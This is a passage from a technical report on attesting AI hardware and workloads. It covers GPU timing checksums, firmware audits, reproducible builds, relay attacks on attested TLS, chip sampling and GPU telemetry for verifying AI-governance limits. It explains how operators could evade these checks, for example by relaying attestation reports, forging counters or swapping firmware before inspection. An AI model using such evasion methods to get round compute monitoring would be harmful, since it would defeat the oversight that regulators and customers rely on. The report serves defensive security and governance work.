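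That result comes from a version that lacks a defence against another attack, in which the attacker runs an altered program while computing the checksum over an untouched copy. To defend against this, the program can rewrite some of its own instructions according to the current checksum, so that the attacker must track and copy every change. The A100 has no instruction for clearing old code from its instruction cache, so the program must be long enough to push the old code out, and the GPU spends time waiting for new instructions.

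| Version | Average time on the GPU | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time for an Intel processor to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-rewriting | 0.4941 s | 99% | 102 s |
| The same, with one added instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 102 s |
| Self-rewriting (1,000 loops) | 0.1309 s | 75% | 47 s |
| Self-rewriting, with an inner loop to fill the waits | 12.40 s | 100% | 2,337 s |

Running the GPU at 75 per cent of peak speed leaves idle time that an attacker can use. The inner loop removes this idle time, but the verifier then needs 39 minutes to check one answer, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They argue that NVIDIA could solve the problem with a small hardware change. As published, SAGE shows that the timing can be precise enough, but no single version is fast to check, fills the GPU and resists both attacks.

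The test also depends on the verifier knowing the exact GPU model and clock speed, because an operator who secretly ran the chip faster would gain time for extra instructions. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the clock speed from outside the chip with electromagnetic measurements. The test also requires that no faster GPU can answer in the chip's place. The verifier therefore runs on the same machine, where sending a message to a distant GPU and back would add a noticeable delay. It runs in an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, and a remote party checks the enclave's attestation before trusting its result. The remote party therefore relies on Intel instead of on a secret key in the GPU.

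SAGE catches malicious programs on the GPU's arithmetic units. It assumes the GPU's hardware and NVIDIA's driver are sound. Its checksum covers the checking program and random filler, not the firmware of the GPU's management processors. Those processors run separately from the arithmetic units, so altered firmware on them might not slow the checksum.

### An auditor who reads the source code

Measuring the firmware again shows which firmware is present but not whether it is secure. In 2023, Microsoft and Google joined the Open Compute Project in launching the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme to address this. Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, explains that each large cloud company used to commission its own audits of the same firmware and keep the results private. Under SAFE, an approved security firm audits the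 firmware once and signs a short report that any customer can read.

Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe how a review proceeds:

1. The maker supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers, and the auditor writes or checks a threat model, which sets out the attacks to consider.
2. The auditor examines the firmware's source code for flaws that could compromise a component. A broader review adds the way components interact, and the broadest also covers physical attacks, such as disturbing the power supply to make the chip skip a check.
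3. The auditor sends the maker a detailed private report. The maker fixes what it can, and the auditor tests the fixes.
4. If the maker asks for it, the auditor publishes a short-form report for that product with that firmware version.

The short-form report identifies the firmware by its hash, so a verifier can look up the hash from a chip's attestation report and find out whether an outside firm has examined that version and which problems remain. The hash is independent of the maker only if the auditor compiles the reviewed source and gets the same bytes. An auditor who copies the hash from the maker has reviewed the source but signed for compiled firmware without checking that it came from that source.

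SAFE has no pass or fail result, so a verifier should not treat a report as approval. Kondziela and colleagues recommend publishing the report even when problems remain, but the maker decides, and if it keeps a bad review private, customers see no report. The auditor's main defence is to refuse to issue a report if the maker has withheld too much information.

An audit can find faults that comparing hashes would not reveal. The SAFE review of Caliptra 0.9 in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) found 26 vulnerabilities, which the developers fixed before publication. But an audit covers only the version the auditor read. The ROM flaw that lets Caliptra report the wrong hash is in version 2.1 and affects a mode that the first generation lacked. For later releases, auditors concentrate on what has changed.

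AMD was among the first companies to prototype publishing a short-form report for a GPU, the MI300X. Such a report does not show what a particular MI300X in a data centre is running. To find that out, a verifier also needs m1 from the chip or m2 from someone who has measured the chip.

### Reference values that rivals create together

Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which two states have agreed to limits on AI and each fears that the other will cheat. The inspecting state does not trust reference values from the other side's chip designer. The inspected state does not want to hand over its private code so that the inspectors can calculate the values themselves. The RAND paper suggests that the two sides emulate a compliant boot together on hardware that keeps the code confidential. An emulator is a program that imitates the chip, and the procedure could run as follows:

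1. Both sides examine the emulator and agree that it measures each boot stage as the real chip should.
2. The inspected side loads its firmware and other start-up code into the confidential machine.
3. Agreed tests inside the machine check that the code complies with the rules.
4. The emulator performs the boot and applies the register update rule to each stage.
5. The machine releases only the test results and the final hashes, and both sides sign them.

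Inspectors can then compare reports from real chips with the jointly signed values. The procedure detects a false reference value, which measuring the chip again would not. It does not detect a chip that reports the agreed hash while running other code, because it examines only files. Step 3 is essential because matching hashes show only that two copies are the same.

If the confidential machine relies on attestation by a chip that one side designed, the other side has to trust what it wanted to check. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality technology is secure only if the inspector has other reasons to trust the underlying hardware. They offer the joint boot as one option but do not report a trial.

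### Manifests, reproducible builds and public logs

A second party's findings are more useful if software can read them. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a draft standard format for reference values. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* explains that a manifest contains one or more modules, each with claims about a device's hardware and firmware. The manifest is a compact binary file that its publisher can sign. NVIDIA publishes these files for several of its network devices. In NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, the set for a switch tray has one module for each component paired with its external root of trust. The two switch chips share a module because they should run the same firmware except briefly during updates.

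A signed manifest can still list incorrect values. The manifest format does not require the signer to be the chip's maker, so an auditor could sign its own manifest, and a relying party could require the maker and at least one of two auditors to list the same hash.

A reproducible build lets outsiders check that hash. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a file that is identical, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons. The compiler may insert the date or process files in whatever order the disk returns them, and either can change the hash. The developers have to remove these differences and publish the exact versions of their tools. They also have to keep the maker's signature separate from the hashed code, because outsiders cannot reproduce the signature.

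If three unrelated groups build the firmware and all get r, then r is the hash of firmware built from the published source, not from a secretly altered version. The exception is when all three use a compiler with the same backdoor, which would give them the same wrong hash. Rebuilding that compiler from its source with a second, unrelated compiler can expose the backdoor. Reproducible builds require access to the source, so outsiders can use them to check Caliptra but not the H100's closed firmware.

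A public log keeps a maker from secretly preparing a special release for one target. If verifiers accept only hashes that appear in the log, the maker must publish the special hash where anyone can ask what it is.

The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes so that verifiers need not download all of it. With four entries h1 to h4, the operator signs the top value:

T = H( H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4) )

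To prove that h3 is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and H(h1 || h2). The verifier computes T from these and h3, and compares it with the signed value. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different customers. Independent witnesses can prevent this by comparing the top values they receive and signing only the one they all see.

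### Measuring a sample of the chips

Reading the flash of every chip in a large data centre takes a long time, and some inspections destroy the chip. Baker and colleagues therefore propose examining a random sample. Suppose an operator has altered 100 of 10,000 chips and an inspector measures 300, chosen at random. The chance that a given choice is unaltered is about 0.99, so the chance of missing every altered chip is about

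0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

The exact figure is slightly lower, at 0.047, because the inspector does not pick the same chip twice. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

| Altered chips among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 50 | 78% | about 580 |
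| 100 | 95% | about 295 |

Sampling suits rules that an operator can break only by altering many chips, such as a limit on large training runs. It offers little protection to a tenant whose model is on one particular GPU. The chance of finding an altered chip depends much more on the share of chips altered than on the size of the fleet. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips were altered, checking a random 300 would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

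The calculation assumes that the inspection always detects an altered chip. If it detects only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered chips falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. It also assumes that the operator cannot react to the selection. An operator who learned which 300 chips the inspector had picked could reinstall the approved firmware on them before the inspector arrived. The operator should therefore have to list every chip before the draw, and the inspector should take control of the selected chips as soon as the draw ends.

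Both sides also need to trust that the chips are selected at random. Each side can choose a secret random number and publish its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the chips. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to fix its number before seeing the other's.

### Measurements that vary from one reading to the next

Firmware consists of exact bits, so two correct measurements of the same firmware have the same hash. Physical readings such as timing, power draw or the start-up pattern of memory cells vary slightly between measurements. Their hashes cannot show that two readings are close, because 0.4941 seconds and 0.4942 seconds give unrelated hashes. Rounding before hashing helps only in part, because almost identical readings can still round to different values. To three decimal places, 0.49449 rounds to 0.494 and 0.49451 to 0.495.

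The simplest solution is a tolerance. The second party signs the reading itself, along with a record of the instrument and conditions, and the verifier accepts the reading if it is close enough to the expected value. SAGE's time limit works this way. When two parties each take a noisy reading, the tolerance has to be wider, because the difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation √2 times that of one. For SAGE, the standard deviation would rise from 0.0009 seconds to about 0.0013 seconds.

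If a timed test wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of honest chips, an inspector who tests 300 honest chips has a 78 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating the test on each rejected chip, and condemning it only after a second failure, reduces the chance of condemning any honest chip to below 1 per cent if the errors are independent. However, retesting also gives an altered chip a second chance to pass.

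Sometimes the verifier needs an exact value, for example to recognize a chip by the start-up pattern of its memory cells. Error-correcting extraction recovers the original pattern from a noisy one. In this example, the inspector first records the pattern w as two blocks of five bits. The inspector then picks a random bit for each block, here 1 and 0, and repeats each one five times to make a codeword c. The correction data s = w ⊕ c has a 1 wherever w and c differ and a 0 wherever they match.

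| Step | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Original pattern w | 10110 | 01101 |
| Codeword c | 11111 | 00000 |
| Correction data s = w ⊕ c | 01001 | 01101 |
| Later reading w′, with one wrong bit per block | 10010 | 01111 |
| w′ ⊕ s | 11011 | 00010 |
| Majority of each block, repeated five times | 11111 | 00000 |
| Recovered pattern (previous line ⊕ s) | 10110 | 01101 |

The recovered pattern equals w exactly, so its hash matches the one the inspector signed at the start. This code corrects up to two wrong bits in each block. If each bit is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a block fails about once in 860 readings. A pattern of 128 blocks would fail in about 14 per cent of readings, so practical designs use stronger codes.

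The correction data can be public, but it reveals part of the pattern. Anyone who has s for a block can narrow w to two possibilities, so five bits from the chip give just one bit of secrecy. A 128-bit secret from this code therefore requires at least 640 memory cells, and more if the cells are biased towards 0 or 1.

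## How reports are tied to a connection, a server and a cluster

A server can pass attestation by forwarding a correct report from another machine, which security researchers call a relay. Suppose the company with the weights connects to a server that has no protected GPU, but whose dishonest operator has rented one elsewhere. The operator passes the company's nonce to the rented GPU and sends back its signed answer. The certificate, signature, nonce and measurements all pass because a genuine chip has just produced the report, so the company sends its weights to the unprotected server.

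The nonce shows that the report is new, but not who is at the other end of the connection. TLS normally establishes that by authenticating the service. However, according to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), a valid TLS identity and a valid report are not enough if they authenticate different endpoints.

### What the device has to sign

To rule out a relay, the device has to sign a value unique to this connection. Reports from confidential virtual machines have room for such a value. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the virtual machine can write any data into a 64-byte field, and the signature covers that field along with the measurements.

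The virtual machine could put a hash of its TLS public key there. The company would then accept a connection only if the other end proved it had the matching private key. This would stop an operator from passing the check by forwarding the report, unless the operator had stolen the private key.

Signing a value derived from the connection's shared secret removes this weakness. Take the earlier Diffie-Hellman example, with the prime 23 and the base 5, where the company's secret number is 6 and the device's is 15. An attacker between them picks the number 3 and sends 5^3 mod 23 = 10 to both sides:

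- The company computes 10^6 mod 23 = 6.
- The device computes 10^15 mod 23 = 5.

The device signs a hash that includes 5, but the company expects one that includes 6, so it rejects the report. The attacker could instead forward the public values unchanged. Both sides would then compute 2 and the report would pass, but the attacker wouldn't know the secret and couldn't read the data. A stolen TLS key wouldn't help the attacker in either case.

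A server with a GPU needs further identities in the signed data:

| Signed value | What it excludes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | An old report | An unpredictable nonce |
| TLS public key | A relay by someone without the private key | A private key that never leaves the virtual machine |
| Value from the shared secret | A relay by someone who has stolen that key | TLS software that keeps session secrets inside the virtual machine |
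| Identity of the virtual machine or server | Another machine with the same software | A list of the machines the company accepts |
| Identity of the GPU | A sound GPU's report in place of an altered GPU's | A driver that sends data only to the GPU that signed |

A signature on these values doesn't show that the keys behind them are secret. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point out that AMD's firmware copies the field supplied by the virtual machine into the report without interpreting it. They also cite a bug that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success. A virtual machine that relied on those numbers alone might create a predictable TLS key, and its report would still look normal.

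### The flaw in attested TLS

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The research found two separate problems with attested TLS, a family of protocols that combine a report with a TLS connection.

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the client to a different server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol. In both, the server sends its report in place of the usual certificate. Without that certificate, the client learns the machine's state but not whose machine it is.

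According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), diversion to another server that also runs approved software in protected memory is a threat only if attackers can physically tamper with that server. An attacker with physical access could extract the attestation key, as researchers did in 2025, and use it to sign any values. The paper proposes that each machine also prove which organization it belongs to.

The other problem is a relay that works even when the client is trying to reach a specific server. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of tying a report to the TLS handshake, the opening exchange that sets up the keys, and all seven failed. Four of the designs each used one value (either of two kinds of client nonce, a value that TLS can export early in the handshake, or the server's public key), and the other three used combinations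 of these.

None of the seven designs links the report to the keys that encrypt the application's data, because none signs a secret shared by the client and server. Adding this link during the handshake is hard because in TLS 1.3 the application keys depend on the handshake messages, including the one that carries the report. The report would have to contain a value that depends on the report itself.

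The relay works only if the attacker obtains the server's temporary TLS private key. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* gives this condition for Cocos AI, a confidential computing system whose versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 are vulnerable on both AMD and Intel processors. The condition also explains why *TEE Anchor* calls designs that sign the server's certificate robust while Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reject them. Those designs are safe only if the attacker does not have the key.

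Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a vendor's reply to the news coverage, argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is correct, but the construction was in use. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues report that the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation on 22 July, and that one IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors the next day.

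Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an attested TLS session between the user's phone and a confidential virtual machine that runs the AI model. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an attacker who compromised one session could reuse its report indefinitely. Meta responded by adding the phone's TLS nonce to every report. This stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but it doesn't stop a relay, because the nonce isn't secret.

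In September 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast vulnerable. Both judgments may be out of date. Meta revised its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), on 20 October. OffSeq's vulnerability record for CVE-2026-100835 (2026), dated 27 September, lists only Contrast versions before 1.16.0 as open to relays.

### Attesting after the handshake

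The proposed repair waits until the connection has its keys. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, set out the following procedure, here with the server as the device:

1. The client and server complete an ordinary TLS handshake, in which the server's certificate shows whose machine it is.
2. The client asks for attestation and includes a nonce in the request.
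3. Both sides use a standard TLS function, the exporter, to derive a 32-byte value e from the connection's secrets and the request.
4. The server calculates b = H(public key || e) and has the attestation key sign b as part of the report.
5. The client calculates b for itself, or has the verifier do so, and rejects the report if the values differ.

In a relay, the two connections have different secrets, so they give different values of e and b. The method still depends on the platform, because the private key must be created and kept inside the protected environment, the TLS software must run there, and the measurements must cover that software. If TLS ended at an ordinary computer in front of the virtual machine, the report would not cover what happened to the data on that computer.

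The draft also forbids the shortcut by which TLS resumes an earlier session, since a resumed connection could carry data before attestation finished.

The IETF has not settled on this method. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) keeps attestation inside the handshake and adds a later round for attesting again. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that the later round may prevent relay attacks, but that attestation inside the handshake then adds complexity for no clear benefit. The IETF working group's charter calls for formal analysis alongside the specification. Sardar's talk abstract, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, described the analysis of the new method as still under way.

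### One server with two reports

A secure connection to the virtual machine protects the weights for only part of their route, because they still have to reach the GPU. Intel's certificates support the virtual machine's report, and NVIDIA's support the GPU's. The company therefore has two chains of trust and needs to know that both reports describe the same server. Otherwise, an operator could pair a sound virtual machine with an altered GPU and present another GPU's report.

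The virtual machine can link its own attestation report to the GPU's. Its driver opens an encrypted session in which the GPU authenticates itself with a certified key. Software in the virtual machine can confirm that the same GPU signed the GPU report, then put a hash of that report into the 64-byte field of the virtual machine's report. The signature on the virtual machine's report then covers both. This works only if the software performs the check correctly, so the virtual machine's measurements must cover that software.

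In April 2025, the security firm CENSUS tested joint attestation on Google Cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes early-access machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's joint service for the processor and GPU did not work there, so CENSUS connected the two procedures itself:

1. The client sends a nonce. The server creates a key pair and certificate, and returns a TDX report containing the nonce and the certificate's hash.
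2. The client checks the report's signature, measurements, nonce and certificate hash.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
4. The server generates a second nonce, attests the GPU and returns a token.
5. The client checks the token with NVIDIA's remote service, then uploads its workload over the same connection.

The second nonce comes from the server, so the client relies on the server's software to get a fresh report from the right GPU. The TDX report also contains a hash of the certificate instead of a value derived from the shared secret, so someone who stole the certificate's private key could relay the report.

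CENSUS then examined which measurements an outsider could reproduce:

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Intel's quoting enclave, which signs TDX reports | CENSUS rebuilt it from source and got the same hash |
| Boot measurements in one runtime register, RTMR1 | CENSUS calculated the value in advance and it matched |
| The virtual machine's start-up firmware | A Google tool reproduced the measurement, but Google had not published the source |
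| Intel's TDX module, which isolates the virtual machine | CENSUS could not rebuild it and had to take the reference value on trust |
| NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine | The GPU's report covers firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself |

A malicious driver could interfere with the GPU session even if the GPU's firmware is sound. CENSUS therefore recommends checking the driver through the processor's attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends secure boot, which allows only drivers signed by the Linux distribution to load, though an old signed driver with a known flaw could still load.

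### A joint result for TDX and NVIDIA GPUs

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for the result of joint attestation on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), one signed token contains separate findings for the TDX platform, the virtual machine and each GPU. The relying party should release its secret only if every component passes and belongs with the others.

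| Binding | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Secret to virtual machine | A temporary public key with which the relying party encrypts the secret |
| Processor, virtual machine and GPUs to one another | A claim with the value "true", "false" or "unknown" |
| Platform report to a physical server | A 16-byte number that identifies the server |
| GPU to GPU | None, because the trust model rules out sharing confidential data between GPUs |

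The temporary key is another defence against relays. If its private half exists only inside the virtual machine, an operator who intercepts the encrypted secret can't decrypt it, whatever connection carried it. The relying party depends on the verifier to confirm that the key came from that virtual machine.

The claim that all components belong together is optional, and Kostal and colleagues do not specify how to test it. Two verifiers could both report "true" after different checks, so a relying party should ask which checks its verifier runs.

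A relying party that reads only the overall status can also miss problems. In the draft's sample token, which only illustrates the format, the status is "affirming" although the Intel platform is out of date and has two relevant security advisories. The verifier also found no reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware.

The result describes the server at the time of attestation, so Kostal and colleagues require the platform to block any GPU added later unless the whole server goes through attestation again.

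### When a sound GPU fails

Google Cloud lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may fail with a mismatch at measurement index 9. Customers can work around it by fully stopping the virtual machine and starting it again, but rebooting from inside the virtual machine does not help. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix.

Frequent false failures make real ones harder to notice. Suppose one GPU in 10,000 has altered firmware, attestation always detects it, and 1 per cent of sound GPUs also fail. Among 10,000 GPUs, there would be one real alarm and about 100 false ones. Only about 1 per cent of failures would come from altered firmware, and staff would soon learn to expect a harmless cause.

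They might then decide to ignore mismatches at index 9. On an H100, the other 63 records would still have to match, but an attacker who could alter the component measured in record 9 would pass the check every time. Google's workaround is safer because the customer restarts the machine and still requires all the records to match.

False failures become more common as the number of chips grows. If each sound chip fails independently with probability f, the chance that at least one of n chips fails is

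F = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| False failure rate for one chip | Server with 8 chips | Cluster with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 9.5% |

An all-or-nothing rule can therefore work for one server but would often stop a large cluster. The operator could instead exclude each failed chip and start the job with the others, as long as the excluded chips receive no keys or data.

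### GPUs and TPUs that work together

A large model may need many chips, which exchange intermediate results as they work. A good report from each of eight GPUs doesn't protect the traffic between them. CENSUS found that NVIDIA's software in April 2025 did not yet enable protected transfers between H100s. The draft by Kostal and colleagues excludes sharing over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. A relying party that follows the draft can use several GPUs for separate work, but can't share one confidential model between them over NVLink.

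The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that plans defences for AI companies against the most capable states, wants accelerators to protect these links themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for encryption between accelerators, and for each accelerator to have its own root of trust, hardware identity and ability to attest. Encryption is useful here only if each chip can verify which chip it is sharing a key with, and the hardware identities would let two accelerators authenticate each other before exchanging data.

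Today's chips do not fully meet this standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell depend on the main processor's protected environment. They want the accelerator to be able to refuse access even when the host is compromised. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the customer's need to trust the main processor. Companies need to ask chip makers for such features years in advance because they cannot add them to finished hardware.

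Mutual authentication would be wasteful in a large cluster if every chip fully verified every other one, because eight chips form 28 pairs but 1,000 chips form 499,500. A verifier could instead check each chip once and sign a list of the accepted public keys. Each chip would accept links only from keys on the list and include the list's hash in its own report. The relying party could then confirm that all the chips were using the same list, and an attested chip from another cluster could not join unnoticed.

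In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which combines its own AI accelerators with AMD EPYC processors and checks the accelerators from the host. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that AMD's protected environment checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. According to AMD, prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in host memory and in transit.

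The customer therefore has to trust the AMD host to check the accelerators correctly. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. It is unclear whether customers will also receive a report signed by each TPU, which they could check, or how the system protects traffic between TPUs. These details matter more because Google plans to let selected customers install the system in their own data centres, where Google does not control the building.

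### Clusters with unattested chips

Older chips without attestation may remain in a cluster alongside newer ones. If 900 of 1,000 chips return good reports and an attested chip sends the model's weights to one of the other 100, the operator may be able to copy them from that chip. To keep the weights secret, attested chips must not share keys or unencrypted data with any chip outside the accepted list.

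Someone checking compliance with a limit on AI training needs to know about the other 100 chips too, but the 900 reports do not show what those chips are doing, or even that they exist. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. The inspector has to account for all the chips in known data centres and look for hidden data centres.

For chips that cannot attest, Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Both sides would examine the taps in advance. Some versions could work with existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips. Researchers still have to develop a way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

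## How to attest to the workload that ran

A GPU can return the same report whether it spent the past month training a model, serving a chatbot or sitting idle, because its measurements cover only firmware and settings. Data-centre operators face a similar problem in their daily work. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) explains that a tested configuration of drivers and cluster software does not determine which applications run on it. Two machines can also run different code under the same label, such as "latest". So NVIDIA added a Google tool that reads the running jobs from Kubernetes, the software that schedules them, and records their models and software images. The tool lists only the kinds of job it recognizes, and it relies on what Kubernetes reports. It helps an operator track its own staff's work but gives little evidence to an outsider who distrusts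 the operator.

Such an outsider might want evidence for any of these claims:

- The machine loaded this code and this model.
- The code ran on this input and produced this output.
- The machine did nothing else.

Proving that a workload ran is harder than proving that it was loaded, and proving that nothing else ran is harder still. A hash can support the claim that the workload was loaded. To prove that it ran, something trustworthy must oversee the run from start to finish. Proving that nothing else ran requires an account of all the machine's time.

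### Hashes of code, weights and data

Measured software in a confidential virtual machine can show what the machine loaded by hashing the program and the weights before using them and including the hashes in the signed report. The reference value could be the hash of a model that an auditor has tested, which a fine-tuned copy would not match.

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes. One hash of the whole file is enough to identify it, but anyone who wants to check a small part has to read all 15 gigabytes. A Merkle tree, the tree of hashes that public logs use, avoids this. If the software splits the file into about 15,000 blocks of one megabyte, the operator can prove that a block belongs to the model by supplying the block and 14 hashes. A GPU that holds only part of a model could check its part this way.

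Hashes can also give away secrets, because anyone who has a hash can test guesses about the data, even though nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. A rival could hash every public model and discover that a private service runs one of them unchanged. Short prompts and yes-or-no answers are even easier to guess. The usual remedy is a salt, a secret random number s that the software hashes together with the data, as H(s || data). The owner gives the salt only to people who are allowed to check the hash. In a Merkle tree, each block needs its own salt. If the blocks shared one, anyone given the salt to check one block could test guesses about all the others.

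Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended this kind of hashing to training data and results. They built a working prototype on a server with an Intel processor and one H100. Software in the confidential virtual machine carries out an operation and hashes what goes in and what comes out. For fine-tuning, the signed report covers:

- the original model and its tokenizer, which turns text into numbers
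- the training settings and the data
- the resulting model
- the GPU's own attestation token and the requester's challenge

Reports can form a chain. The fine-tuning report contains the hash of the new model, and a later report on a chat answer contains the same hash along with the hashes of the question and the answer. A customer with both reports can trace the answer to a particular dataset without seeing the dataset or the weights.

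Large datasets complicate this, because they often stay on a disk that the host controls. If the software hashed the whole disk first, the host could change a record before training used it. The prototype therefore hashes each record as it reads it. But training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead use a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together. In a toy version that keeps the remainder after division by 23, records with hashes 3, 5 and 7 multiply to 105 in any order, which leaves 13. Each record's hash also includes its position in the dataset, so the host cannot return record 9 when the software asks for record 2.

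The time that attestation adds depends heavily on where the data are stored. One test job calculated statistics for BookCorpus, a large collection of books. With the dataset in protected memory, hashing took 3 seconds of a job that lasted more than five and a half hours. With the dataset on disk, the job took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74 per cent. Chantasantitam and colleagues report this overhead as 42.5 per cent because they divide the extra time by the new total. They report an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations.

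They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, assuming sound hardware and leaving out physical attacks. They used a single GPU, and the largest model they trained from scratch had 124 million parameters, so the method is still untested on the clusters that train frontier models.

### Proof of execution

A program could load an approved model, report its hash, and then answer questions with a different model. The verifier can rule this out by requiring a virtual machine whose measured software is known to use the model it hashes. The verifier then has to trust everything in that virtual machine that could interfere, including the operating system.

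Proof of execution reduces the amount of software that the verifier must trust. A small trusted component starts one function, protects it while it runs, and signs the result only if the function finishes. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built such a system for neural networks on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in sensors. The chip has a protected area for keys and trusted code, while ordinary software runs outside it. After the trusted code has checked the program and model against their registered hashes, one run proceeds as follows:

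1. The user sends a signed request with the input settings and the next value of a usage counter.
2. The trusted code checks the signature, the counter and the number of runs that the user has left.
3. It turns off interrupts, so that no other software can take control, and starts the function at its fixed entry point.
4. The function reads the sensor, runs the neural network and returns control.
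5. The trusted code locks the function's memory again and signs the result.

The proof is

σ = Sign(k, F || u || M || x || y)

where k is the device's attestation key, F the program, u the counter, M the model's identifier, x the input settings and y the output. (The signature also covers the public key of the program's owner.) If someone resets the chip halfway through, it produces no proof. If someone submits an old proof, the counter gives it away. The sensor reading stays on the chip, so a verifier can confirm how a camera classified an image without seeing the image.

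Protecting the run added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to an inference of about 1,161 milliseconds. This excludes the 230 milliseconds spent on the signature, but any device that signs its answers has to spend a similar amount of time. The trusted code was 1,523 lines long, compared with 34,865 if the inference software had also been in the protected area. In tests, the chip blocked attempts to read the protected weights, replay a request and exceed the permitted number of runs.

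A valid proof does not mean that the answer is right, because the trusted code signs whatever the inference program returns, even if that program has a bug. The method also suits a small chip much better than a GPU. The test network took up 76 kilobytes, and the microcontroller could stop all other work for more than a second. A data-centre GPU runs thousands of threads, often for several customers, and shares each job with the main processor. For GPUs, the closest working equivalent is the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues, which requires the verifier to trust much more software.

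### Timing and memory tests on GPUs

GPUs have counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress these counters. The host can then send the verifier a false value, even a signed one. For a counter to be strong evidence, the chip would have to store it where the host cannot change it, and sign its value together with the verifier's nonce. The H100 has no sealed log of this kind.

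Monfared and colleagues therefore looked for ways to detect activity without trusting the host or GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. Other work on the GPU competes for the same circuits or memory, so the answer arrives late. They tried four kinds of puzzle on two NVIDIA GPUs, the older T4 and the H100.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What the test found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
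| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash is below a target | On a T4, a 9 GB language model delayed answers more than a 2 GB one; times vary widely, so the verifier needs many samples | Continuous power and memory use; slows other work noticeably |
| Delay function | Square large numbers repeatedly, where each step needs the previous result | On a T4, times were much steadier and shifted when language models ran | Continuous power and memory use; slows other work noticeably |
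| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | On an H100, larger models caused longer delays | High power use in the circuits that AI models need most |
| Memory residency | Hash random data that should be in the GPU's own memory | On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were elsewhere | Little extra power, but 60 GB of the GPU's memory |

Checking a matrix product takes far fewer operations than computing it. To test whether A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, allowing for rounding. If r is made of random zeros and ones, a wrong C passes at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds of this test, which reduces the chance to at most 1 in 32. For matrices of this size, five rounds take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication.

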